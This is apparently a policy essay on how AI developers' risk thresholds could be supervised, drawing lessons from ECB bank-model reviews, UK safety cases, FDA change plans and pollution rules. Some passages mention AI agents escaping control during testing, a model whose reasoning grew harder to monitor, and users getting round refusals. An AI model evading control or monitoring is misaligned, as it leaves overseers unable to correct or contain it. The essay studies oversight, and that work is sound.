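A 2022 study by Behn and colleagues in the *Journal of Finance* examined a reform that let banks estimate some of the inputs to their capital requirements. Banks underestimated risk more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. They don't accuse the banks of fraud, and banks didn't lower their estimates for existing borrowers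 when a portfolio moved to the new approach. Underestimation was also greater at banks that were short of capital, and the mismatch between capital and losses was greater where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs. The study does not weigh these problems against possible benefits such as increased lending.

AI developers have a similar incentive, and they too could produce low figures without falsifying anything. Staff might stop improving a test once the score was comfortably below the threshold. An independent evaluator's score could reveal this. The German data offer some support for this idea. The gap between banks' estimates seemed smaller for companies with an outside credit rating, which supervisors could compare with the estimates, though only 0.1% of the companies had one.

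However, AI regulators can't check risk estimates against actual outcomes in the same way. If a bank has 10,000 loans with an average estimated default risk of 1% a year, it expects 100 defaults a year. If it has 150, the estimate was probably too low, at least outside a recession. An AI developer might claim that its models have a less than 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Even if the risk stayed constant, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to support that claim with 95% confidence, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

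### The European Central Bank's review

The ECB spent five years checking whether banks' internal models met the rules. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Inspectors used a common guide and standard data requests, and other experts checked the inspectors' reports so that similar faults led to similar findings.

The inspectors made more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe. The ECB concluded that banks could continue to use their models, but 74% of its 253 decisions included at least one limitation, such as a ban on using a model for certain loans. The limitations and the model changes approved during the review raised the risk-weighted assets covered by these models by 12%, or about €275 billion. The ECB acknowledged in its press release that the banks had more risk than they had estimated (ECB, 2021).

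The ECB attributes some of the findings to unclear guidance or to differences in how national authorities had understood the rules, rather than to failings by the banks. An AI regulator should expect some findings in its first reviews to have similar causes, because the Code doesn't define "measurable".

Banks had particular difficulty modelling loans to large companies and other banks, because these borrowers rarely default and there were few past defaults to learn from. The ECB made at least one severe finding in 96% of its investigations of these models. Some banks had based their loss estimates on unrepresentative data. The ECB imposed limits to keep capital from falling too low. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, went further, deciding to bar banks from using their own models for some of these estimates. It did the same for operational risk, which includes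 losses from fraud and failed systems, so the ECB left those models out of its review.

This is the part of banking most like frontier AI, where severe harms have few precedents. It suggests that regulators should rely least on a company's own probability estimates for rare events, and should require a minimum level of protection whatever the estimate. The AI Office could still check estimates of more frequent events, such as how often users get round a model's refusals. If a developer predicts that 1% of such attempts will succeed, a week of data can be enough to show that the prediction is wrong.

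The wording of banking rules affected what the ECB could demand. It mostly told banks to document, analyse and justify what they did when the rules let them design their own method, and was more likely to tell them to change their method when the rules were precise. If the AI Office objects to "significant help" as a threshold, it may similarly get a longer explanation rather than a stricter threshold.

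Corrections also took time. More than 40% of the ECB's orders gave banks 12 to 18 months to comply, and only a quarter gave them less than a year. An AI developer could replace its models several times in that period. But when a fault made capital too low, the ECB acted immediately, for example by requiring a more conservative calculation. An AI regulator would need a similar interim measure, such as restricting access to a model while the developer repairs its test.

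### Making the operator prove that a site is safe

British nuclear and offshore operators must write a safety case, a documented argument that their site is safe to operate in a particular way. The offshore rule followed the 1988 destruction of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that the operator or owner of every installation submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for acceptance, according to HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces nuclear site licence conditions that require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

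At the nuclear plants Hunterston B and Hinkley Point B, for example, the graphite in the reactor cores cracks with age, so the operator, EDF Energy, had to argue that the plants could still run safely. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the revised safety case set new operating limits. The regulator, ONR, assessed the argument using its own specialists, inspections and outside experts. It accepted the case on condition that EDF revised its inspection and monitoring strategy, and it also made further recommendations.

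EDF also had to review the safety of both plants every ten years. ONR found the latest review adequate, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF Energy graphite review gets regulatory guidance*. The operator decides the scope and structure of the review, but ONR publishes what it expects and wants every finding included in an approved action plan. ONR tells its inspectors to judge both how the operator organises its reviews and what they produce. The AI Office could judge framework assessments the same way.

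Offshore operators have less time between reviews, as *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) require a thorough review at least every five years. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains that operators must send the regulator a summary, and that revising a safety case for a material change does not restart the five-year period. The EU Code's 12-month deadline needs a similar clarification. Inspectors also rate the reviews against the criteria for good and bad performance in HSE's published *Thorough review inspection guide*.

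An offshore operator can't make a material change until the regulator accepts an updated safety case. *Health & Safety*, guidance from the industry's trade body, OEUK, quotes the official test that a change is likely to be material if it alters "the basis on which the original safety case was accepted". The operator makes the initial judgement, but HSE's *Material change to a safety case* says that under the earlier 2005 rules the regulator could challenge it, inspect the safety case at any time and order a revision.

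This test would catch changes that don't show up in a score. Suppose a regulator had accepted the invented developer's argument that its model was safe because novices fail at hands-on laboratory work. The developer then releases a version that can watch a novice through a camera and correct the novice's mistakes. The new model still scores 66% on the virology questions, below the 70% threshold, but it undermines the argument. Under the offshore rule, the developer would have to wait for the regulator to accept a new argument.

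A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the company. An offshore operator has to convince the regulator that its operation is safe before going ahead, whereas California's attorney general has to show that an AI developer broke its framework. To review safety cases, the AI Office would need enough specialists to spot arguments that are persuasive but wrong.

The review periods are much too long for AI. A developer that released a model every four months would release 15 models between five-yearly reviews and 30 between ten-yearly ones. Engineers also expected the graphite to crack and could inspect it for damage. Evaluators can't check as directly what a new model can do, so its safety case would depend on less certain evidence.

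### Approving future changes in advance

To regulate medical software that changes often, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its first application to sell a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). The FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024 and the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

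Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* explains that such a plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their impact.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on scans from more hospitals and release the new version immediately, as long as that version finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set and gives no more false alarms than the old one. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it needs a new application, because the plan doesn't cover that change. Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* likewise describes the exemption from new applications as applying only to changes the plan covers.

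| | Regulator must approve | Company can proceed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank risk models (EU)** | Material changes, though the inspection can now come later | Other changes, with notice before or after |
| **Offshore installations (UK)** | Changes to the basis of the accepted safety case | Other revisions |
| **AI medical software (US)** | Significant changes outside the plan | Changes the plan covers |
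| **AI safety frameworks (EU Code)** | None | All changes, with a changelog for the AI Office |

AI developers could use such a plan to replace outdated tests. The regulator would approve the method for choosing harder tests and setting their thresholds once, instead of arguing about every new test. The plan could also let developers update their misuse filters whenever a new version blocks at least as many attacks as the old one.

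Advance approval would work much less well for new models. The manufacturer of the stroke software knows what each update is for and can test that one task. A general-purpose model may gain abilities that its developer didn't intend, so the developer can't list them all in advance. It can only say what it will do if it finds a dangerous one, which safety frameworks already do. The FDA's final guidance is also too recent to show whether advance approval keeps devices safe over many updates.

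### Whether making companies plan reduces harm

California's and New York's AI laws are examples of management-based regulation. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) explains that risk rules have traditionally told companies what method to use, or set a goal and let them choose the method. Management-based rules instead require each company to review its own processes and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing risk.

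*Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) gives the example of Responsible Care, a programme run by the chemical industry's trade association. Managers must assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train employees and decide how to inform the surrounding community. The programme doesn't specify which technology to install or how safe the plant has to be.

This approach makes most sense when companies differ too much for one technical rule to fit them all and the regulator can't easily measure the danger. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. The obvious risk is that a company will write a plan without changing how it operates.

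Pollution law gives regulators some reason to think that planning duties can change what companies do. Fourteen American states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals, and Bennear used the differences between states to evaluate the rules. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* similarly uses the dates and features of state pollution-prevention programmes, as well as a 1990 federal law. It reports strong evidence that such measures can affect how much toxic pollution individual plants release.

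The main weakness of this evidence is that plants report their own releases. A Brandeis University version of *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring could make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that expects an inspection may start to report pollution it used to leave out, so its reported releases could rise while its pollution falls. If regulators can't verify the reports, a plant can report lower releases without polluting less.

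A similar study of AI frameworks would be much harder to run. Only twelve developers have published a framework, and many of them sell the same models in California and the EU, so there is no good comparison group. There is also no yearly total of severe AI harm to compare before and after a law takes effect.

The nearest equivalent may be a count of incidents. OpenAI, for example, told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a new rule made developers monitor their agents more closely, the count would probably rise at first, even if the agents escaped no more often. Regulators could make the figures more useful by having outsiders check a sample of the logs. They should also ask how many hours of testing each developer monitored, because ten escapes in 1,000 hours is a worse record than 20 in 10,000.

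## How much freedom developers should keep

British offshore operators can't start work until a regulator accepts their safety case, while an AI developer in California only has to publish a framework and follow it. Experts, lawmakers and companies disagree about which approach AI rules should follow. Some want developers to set and disclose their own thresholds, leaving the public and the courts to respond. Others want a regulator to judge whether the thresholds are adequate, or governments to set the limits themselves. Critics of the stricter rules say fixed thresholds are premature.

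### Publish the thresholds and let others respond

Much of the reasoning behind California's SB 53 comes from a group of academics whom Governor Newsom asked for advice in September 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that the science of testing AI models is immature and the industry is opaque in key areas. It therefore recommends policies that produce evidence, starting with requiring companies to publish information about their systems.

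Their motto is "trust but verify", so besides publication they support whistleblower protection, legal safe harbours for outsiders who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes the group's three leaders as saying the act moves towards these principles. It also notes that a state department will recommend updates to the law every year. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the act as a way to build evidence for later rules without halting a valuable technology.

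This approach has broad support. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that more than 20 technology and youth safety groups backed the bill, and that Meta called it "a positive step". It also requires little of the state, which doesn't need to know where a threshold should be. If the hypothetical developer publishes its 70% threshold for virology questions, any biologist can point out that such questions don't test laboratory skill.

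However, the developer doesn't have to listen. Customers who use its model to write software have little reason to leave over a biological threshold, because the victims of an attack would mostly be other people. Disclosure works best when the people who read it are the ones at risk and can take their business elsewhere. SB 53 also does more for the "trust" half of "trust but verify" than for the "verify" half, because it protects whistleblowers but doesn't require outside audits.

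### Let a regulator judge whether they are adequate

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for letting developers write the thresholds under close supervision. It distinguishes principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", from rules, such as a duty to test models with a named protocol. Rules are easy to enforce and make clear what companies must do, but they can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are harder to enforce and leave companies less certain about what is required.

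One proposal is to start mostly with principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. Regulators would then add more rules as good practice becomes clear. They would require developers to have a safety framework but wouldn't yet prescribe its thresholds, because experts disagree about which safeguards suit which AI capabilities and the companies hold most of the relevant knowledge.

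This supervision is demanding. Schuett and colleagues suggest that developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a new model, and that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. They also name the seven assumptions behind their advice and say that a more rule-based approach might be better if those assumptions are wrong. Most of them still look sound more than two years later.

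| Assumption in 2024 | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Still true: OpenAI's models went from High to Critical cyber risk in seven months |
| Many safety practices are new | Still true: METR got three very different time horizons for one model |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Partly true: AISI and METR have built important tests too |
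| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Supported by several loosened commitments |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | True of the AI Office, less so of AISI |
| Regulators are better at judging practices than at writing detailed rules | Unknown: the AI Office hasn't published a judgement of any framework |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Disputed: Meta gave uncertainty as a reason for not signing the Code |

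The assumption that regulators can judge developers' practices matters most. Judging a threshold is often easier than writing one, so a regulator who knows too little to write a threshold may still know enough to judge one, though an opponent could dispute this. For example, the AI Office doesn't need to know the right score to see that the hypothetical developer has no evidence linking 70% on an exam to what novices can do in a laboratory. It can reject the justification, ask for a better one and consult outside experts about the reply.

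The Office has more difficulty judging a threshold when the developer has a plausible argument and most of the evidence. Schuett and colleagues accept that developers' incentives make both principles and rules risky. A company may interpret a principle in its own favour or look for loopholes in a rule.

### How the Code's drafters chose

The drafters of the EU Code had to decide which requirements should be principles and which should be rules. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led the work, including Markus Anderljung, who had co-written *From Principles to Rules*, and Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336 more.

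The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that measures should be hard to circumvent and specific enough for companies to know how to meet them, but also that the Code should be quick to update. If a developer finds a less burdensome method that is at least as safe, the Code should recognise it. These aims conflict because a measure that specifies exactly what to do leaves less room for a better method.

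In that March 2025 draft, the chairs left out key performance indicators (KPIs), which are set measures of whether a company is meeting a commitment. They strengthened the reporting commitments instead and told readers not to expect KPIs in the final version.

Suppose the Code had included a KPI requiring developers to have outsiders repeat at least 90% of their dangerous-capability tests. The AI Office could have checked compliance by counting, but a developer could have met the target by having outsiders repeat the easy tests and skip the one that mattered. Without the KPI, the developer has to explain which tests outsiders repeated and why. The Office can object to a bad choice, but only if its staff can recognise one.

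The final Code still contains precise rules, mostly about procedure, such as deadlines for submitting and reassessing a framework. It leaves the developer to decide how much biological ability is too much. This is close to what Schuett and colleagues had advised, since they thought regulators could already specify what developers should report. It also means that the AI Office can most easily prove the least important breaches, such as a late document, because identifying a threshold that is too high takes expertise.

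The Code's drafters were under pressure from both sides. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei and Artigas (2025) wrote on behalf of people who had negotiated the AI Act for the Parliament and the member states. They asked the Commission to ensure a "clear, concrete and strong" Code and, if necessary, to reject one that wasn't. In July, days before the Code appeared, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause on parts of the Act, including some duties for general-purpose models (Agence Europe, *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*).

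Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, defends the Code as a way to change what the EU expects of developers without reopening the law. He recounts that the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before general-purpose models were a political priority, and that negotiators agreed on rules for them 32 months later, in December 2023. If the length of tasks that models can do doubled every four months, it would grow 256-fold over that period, so a threshold written into the Act itself could be badly out of date before lawmakers amended it.

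### Let governments set the limits

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that industry alone can't decide how much risk is tolerable. Companies and the public are willing to accept different levels of risk, and so are different countries. Infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one, which has no say in a developer's framework.

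In one survey, 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk, and almost 97% thought it was technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately after a breach. This suggests that many experts don't want developers to have the final say. But the survey doesn't settle how much freedom developers should keep, because a third party needn't be a government and a feasible halt may still be unwise.

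Raman and colleagues call for "good, not perfect" thresholds, set cautiously and with a margin of safety, rather than have governments wait for better science. If a model that can copy itself is unacceptable, for example, the threshold should apply several steps before a model can do so. Governments would decide how severe a harm must be to count as intolerable, and developers would have to show that their models stay within the limit.

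Their proposals also show that a threshold written by someone outside the industry may still not be measurable. The weapons threshold applies when a model is "substantially more useful" than sources such as scientific literature, which is as vague as the hypothetical developer's "significant help". Other examples leave the figures as x% and y% for someone else to fill in.

A government could set the tolerable risk and let each developer work out what it means for its models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a process in which the government or developer defines a limit in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm, models how AI could cause that harm, and identifies the abilities that would push the risk above the limit. Setting the limit first makes it harder for a company to see its risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. It also lets regulators apply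 the same standard to the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons without prescribing specific safeguards.

Suppose a government says that an AI model may add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a biological attack. For risks this small, the largest acceptable gain in an attacker's chance of success is roughly

tolerable added risk per year ÷ number of attempts per year.

If someone attempts an attack once every ten years, the limit is 0.01 ÷ 0.1 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. If there are ten attempts a year, the limit is 0.01 ÷ 10 = 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. The same tolerance therefore leads to thresholds that differ a hundredfold, depending on the rate of attempts, which intelligence services are more likely to know than a developer is.

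The stricter threshold would also be impossible to test directly. If 20% of novices succeed without the model, detecting a rise to 20.1% by the usual statistical standards would take about 2.5 million people in each group. A developer would have to rely on indirect evidence and would have a reason to choose assumptions that led to a low estimate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recognises both problems and concludes that, for now, risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds and decisions about models but not determine them.

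Even so, a public limit would be useful. The developer and the regulator could argue about the number of attempts and the size of the gain, instead of whether the company finds the remaining risk acceptable. The government would also have to defend how much risk it accepts to voters, as it should, since they bear that risk.

### Don't fix thresholds yet

Meta is the best-known company to have refused to sign the Code. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, as saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Kaplan argued that the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the AI Act. He also shared other businesses' concern that it would "throttle" the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that want to build on them.

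Kaplan criticizes the Code as a whole and doesn't single out its rules on thresholds. His claim that the Code overreaches is easier to make against its detailed procedures than against its basic requirement that developers assess and control severe risks, because Article 55 requires that too. Meta's praise for SB 53 suggests that the company objects less to publishing its thresholds than to having a regulator judge them.

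Some supporters of regulation make a stronger case against fixing thresholds now. Schuett and colleagues doubt that prescribing specific safety practices too early would reduce risks to an acceptable level without also limiting beneficial uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, often neglecting outside factors such as who might attack, and that they measure added risk against different baselines. A threshold that ignores the likelihood of harm can be too strict if attackers have no access to the model or society has improved its defences.

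Suppose a law passed in 2024 had required developers to restrict any model that scored above 70% on a virology exam. Biologists would have lost access to useful models as scores rose, yet the large 2025 trial found no significant benefit for novices using such models in the laboratory. Companies would also have kept paying for the exam after better tests appeared, because the law named it.

This is a good reason not to write a particular test into law, but a weaker reason to have no limits at all. Bommasani and colleagues point out that early choices about a technology can shape it for a long time, so waiting has lasting effects too. Once thousands of companies depend on a model, withdrawing it is far more disruptive than delaying its release would have been. Lawmakers can also give a threshold an expiry date, which would force them to review it.

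### Proposals to make developers' choices visible and check them

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, agrees that fixed standards may be the wrong target for regulators. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where a developer must make a judgement that science alone can't settle. Developers would explain what they chose at each point and why. The Office could compare these choices across companies and over time, but it wouldn't dictate them.

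Her first example is how OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request in a capability test, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. This choice is cautious because it risks overstating the model's ability rather than understating it, but another developer could choose differently.

The choice can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose the invented developer's model answers 240 of the 400 virology questions correctly, gets 100 wrong and refuses 60.

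| How the developer counts refusals | Score | Above the 70% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| As correct answers | 300 of 400, or 75% | Yes |
| As wrong answers | 240 of 400, or 60% | No |
| Leaves them out | 240 of 340, or 70.6% | Yes |

With a taxonomy, the Office would see at once if six developers counted refusals as correct and one counted them as wrong, and it could ask that one to explain why. Martino Lena's other examples are OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Anthropic's decision not to give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release. All three examples come from public documents, so the Office could draft a first version of the taxonomy without waiting for companies to cooperate.

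Developers could still fill in the taxonomy with empty phrases, and a choice isn't right just because every company makes it. But the proposal would make disclosure more useful, since a reader can learn more from seven answers to the same question than from seven differently organised frameworks. It would also help the AI Office see where to demand a justification.

A taxonomy relies on developers to describe their choices truthfully. An open letter from the think tanks The Future Society and Pour Demain and the French AI safety centre CeSIA, supported by Stuart Russell, called for the EU to verify developers' claims. According to Uuk, the signatories also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

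The EU uses compute to help decide which models face the strictest duties, so a developer that undercounted it could avoid the rules on frameworks altogether. The AI Office would need more specialists and secure facilities to check such claims. The investment would be worthwhile under almost any of the approaches, because neither the public nor a regulator can judge a threshold properly if the scores are wrong.

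### Where the positions part

Thresholds set by governments need to be measurable so that companies and courts can tell when a model has crossed one. Disclosure rules can work with vaguer wording, though it gives readers less to use. Testers can run a simulated cyberattack hundreds of times if they can pay for it, but for biological weapons, trials with novices have been too small to measure even a doubling of success. A government could therefore set numerical triggers for some cyber abilities long before it could for biological weapons.

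They also disagree about what to conclude when developers loosen their commitments under pressure. Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on competitors, and OpenAI removed manipulation from its main framework. Supporters of disclosure can reply that outsiders know about both changes because the companies published them. But publication didn't prevent either change, which favours a minimum that every developer has to meet, whether a regulator enforces it case by case or a government writes it down.

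A regulator's budget partly determines how much it can know. AISI has shown that a government body can build demanding tests and use them on unreleased models. But the best evidence about automated research at Anthropic came from inside the company, and no public body could have gathered it from outside. The case for supervision therefore depends on whether governments can get access like an employee's and hire people who can use it.

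How much harm a wrong rule does depends on whether it is too strict or too lax. Suppose a strict threshold delays a useful model, which costs $2 billion, to guard against a disaster that would cost $500 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points (2 ÷ 500). Someone who expects a reduction of 0.01 points will think the rule wasteful, while someone who expects two points will think it cheap. The calculation leaves out deaths and permanent damage, which favour caution, but also the patients who might have benefited from faster research. A wrong rule does less harm in either direction if regulators can correct it within months.

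Each side should change its mind if certain evidence appears.

| Position | Finding that should weaken it |
|---|---|
| Developers disclose and others respond | Developers keep loosening published thresholds without losing customers, staff or court cases |
| A regulator judges adequacy | Regulators with full access keep approving thresholds that later prove too high, or can't agree on what is adequate |
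| Governments set the limits | Sound estimates of the same risk continue to differ a hundredfold, so that nobody can tell whether a model is within the limit |
| Fixed thresholds are premature | Independent teams get consistent results from a test, and those results predict what real attackers can do |

The AI Office could test the case for supervision without waiting for a disaster or a court ruling. It could give two teams the same framework, model report and test records, and ask each separately whether every threshold is adequate. If the teams usually agreed, and for similar reasons, developers would have less cause to call the Office's judgements arbitrary. If they often disagreed, the Office would know which parts of the Code need firmer rules.
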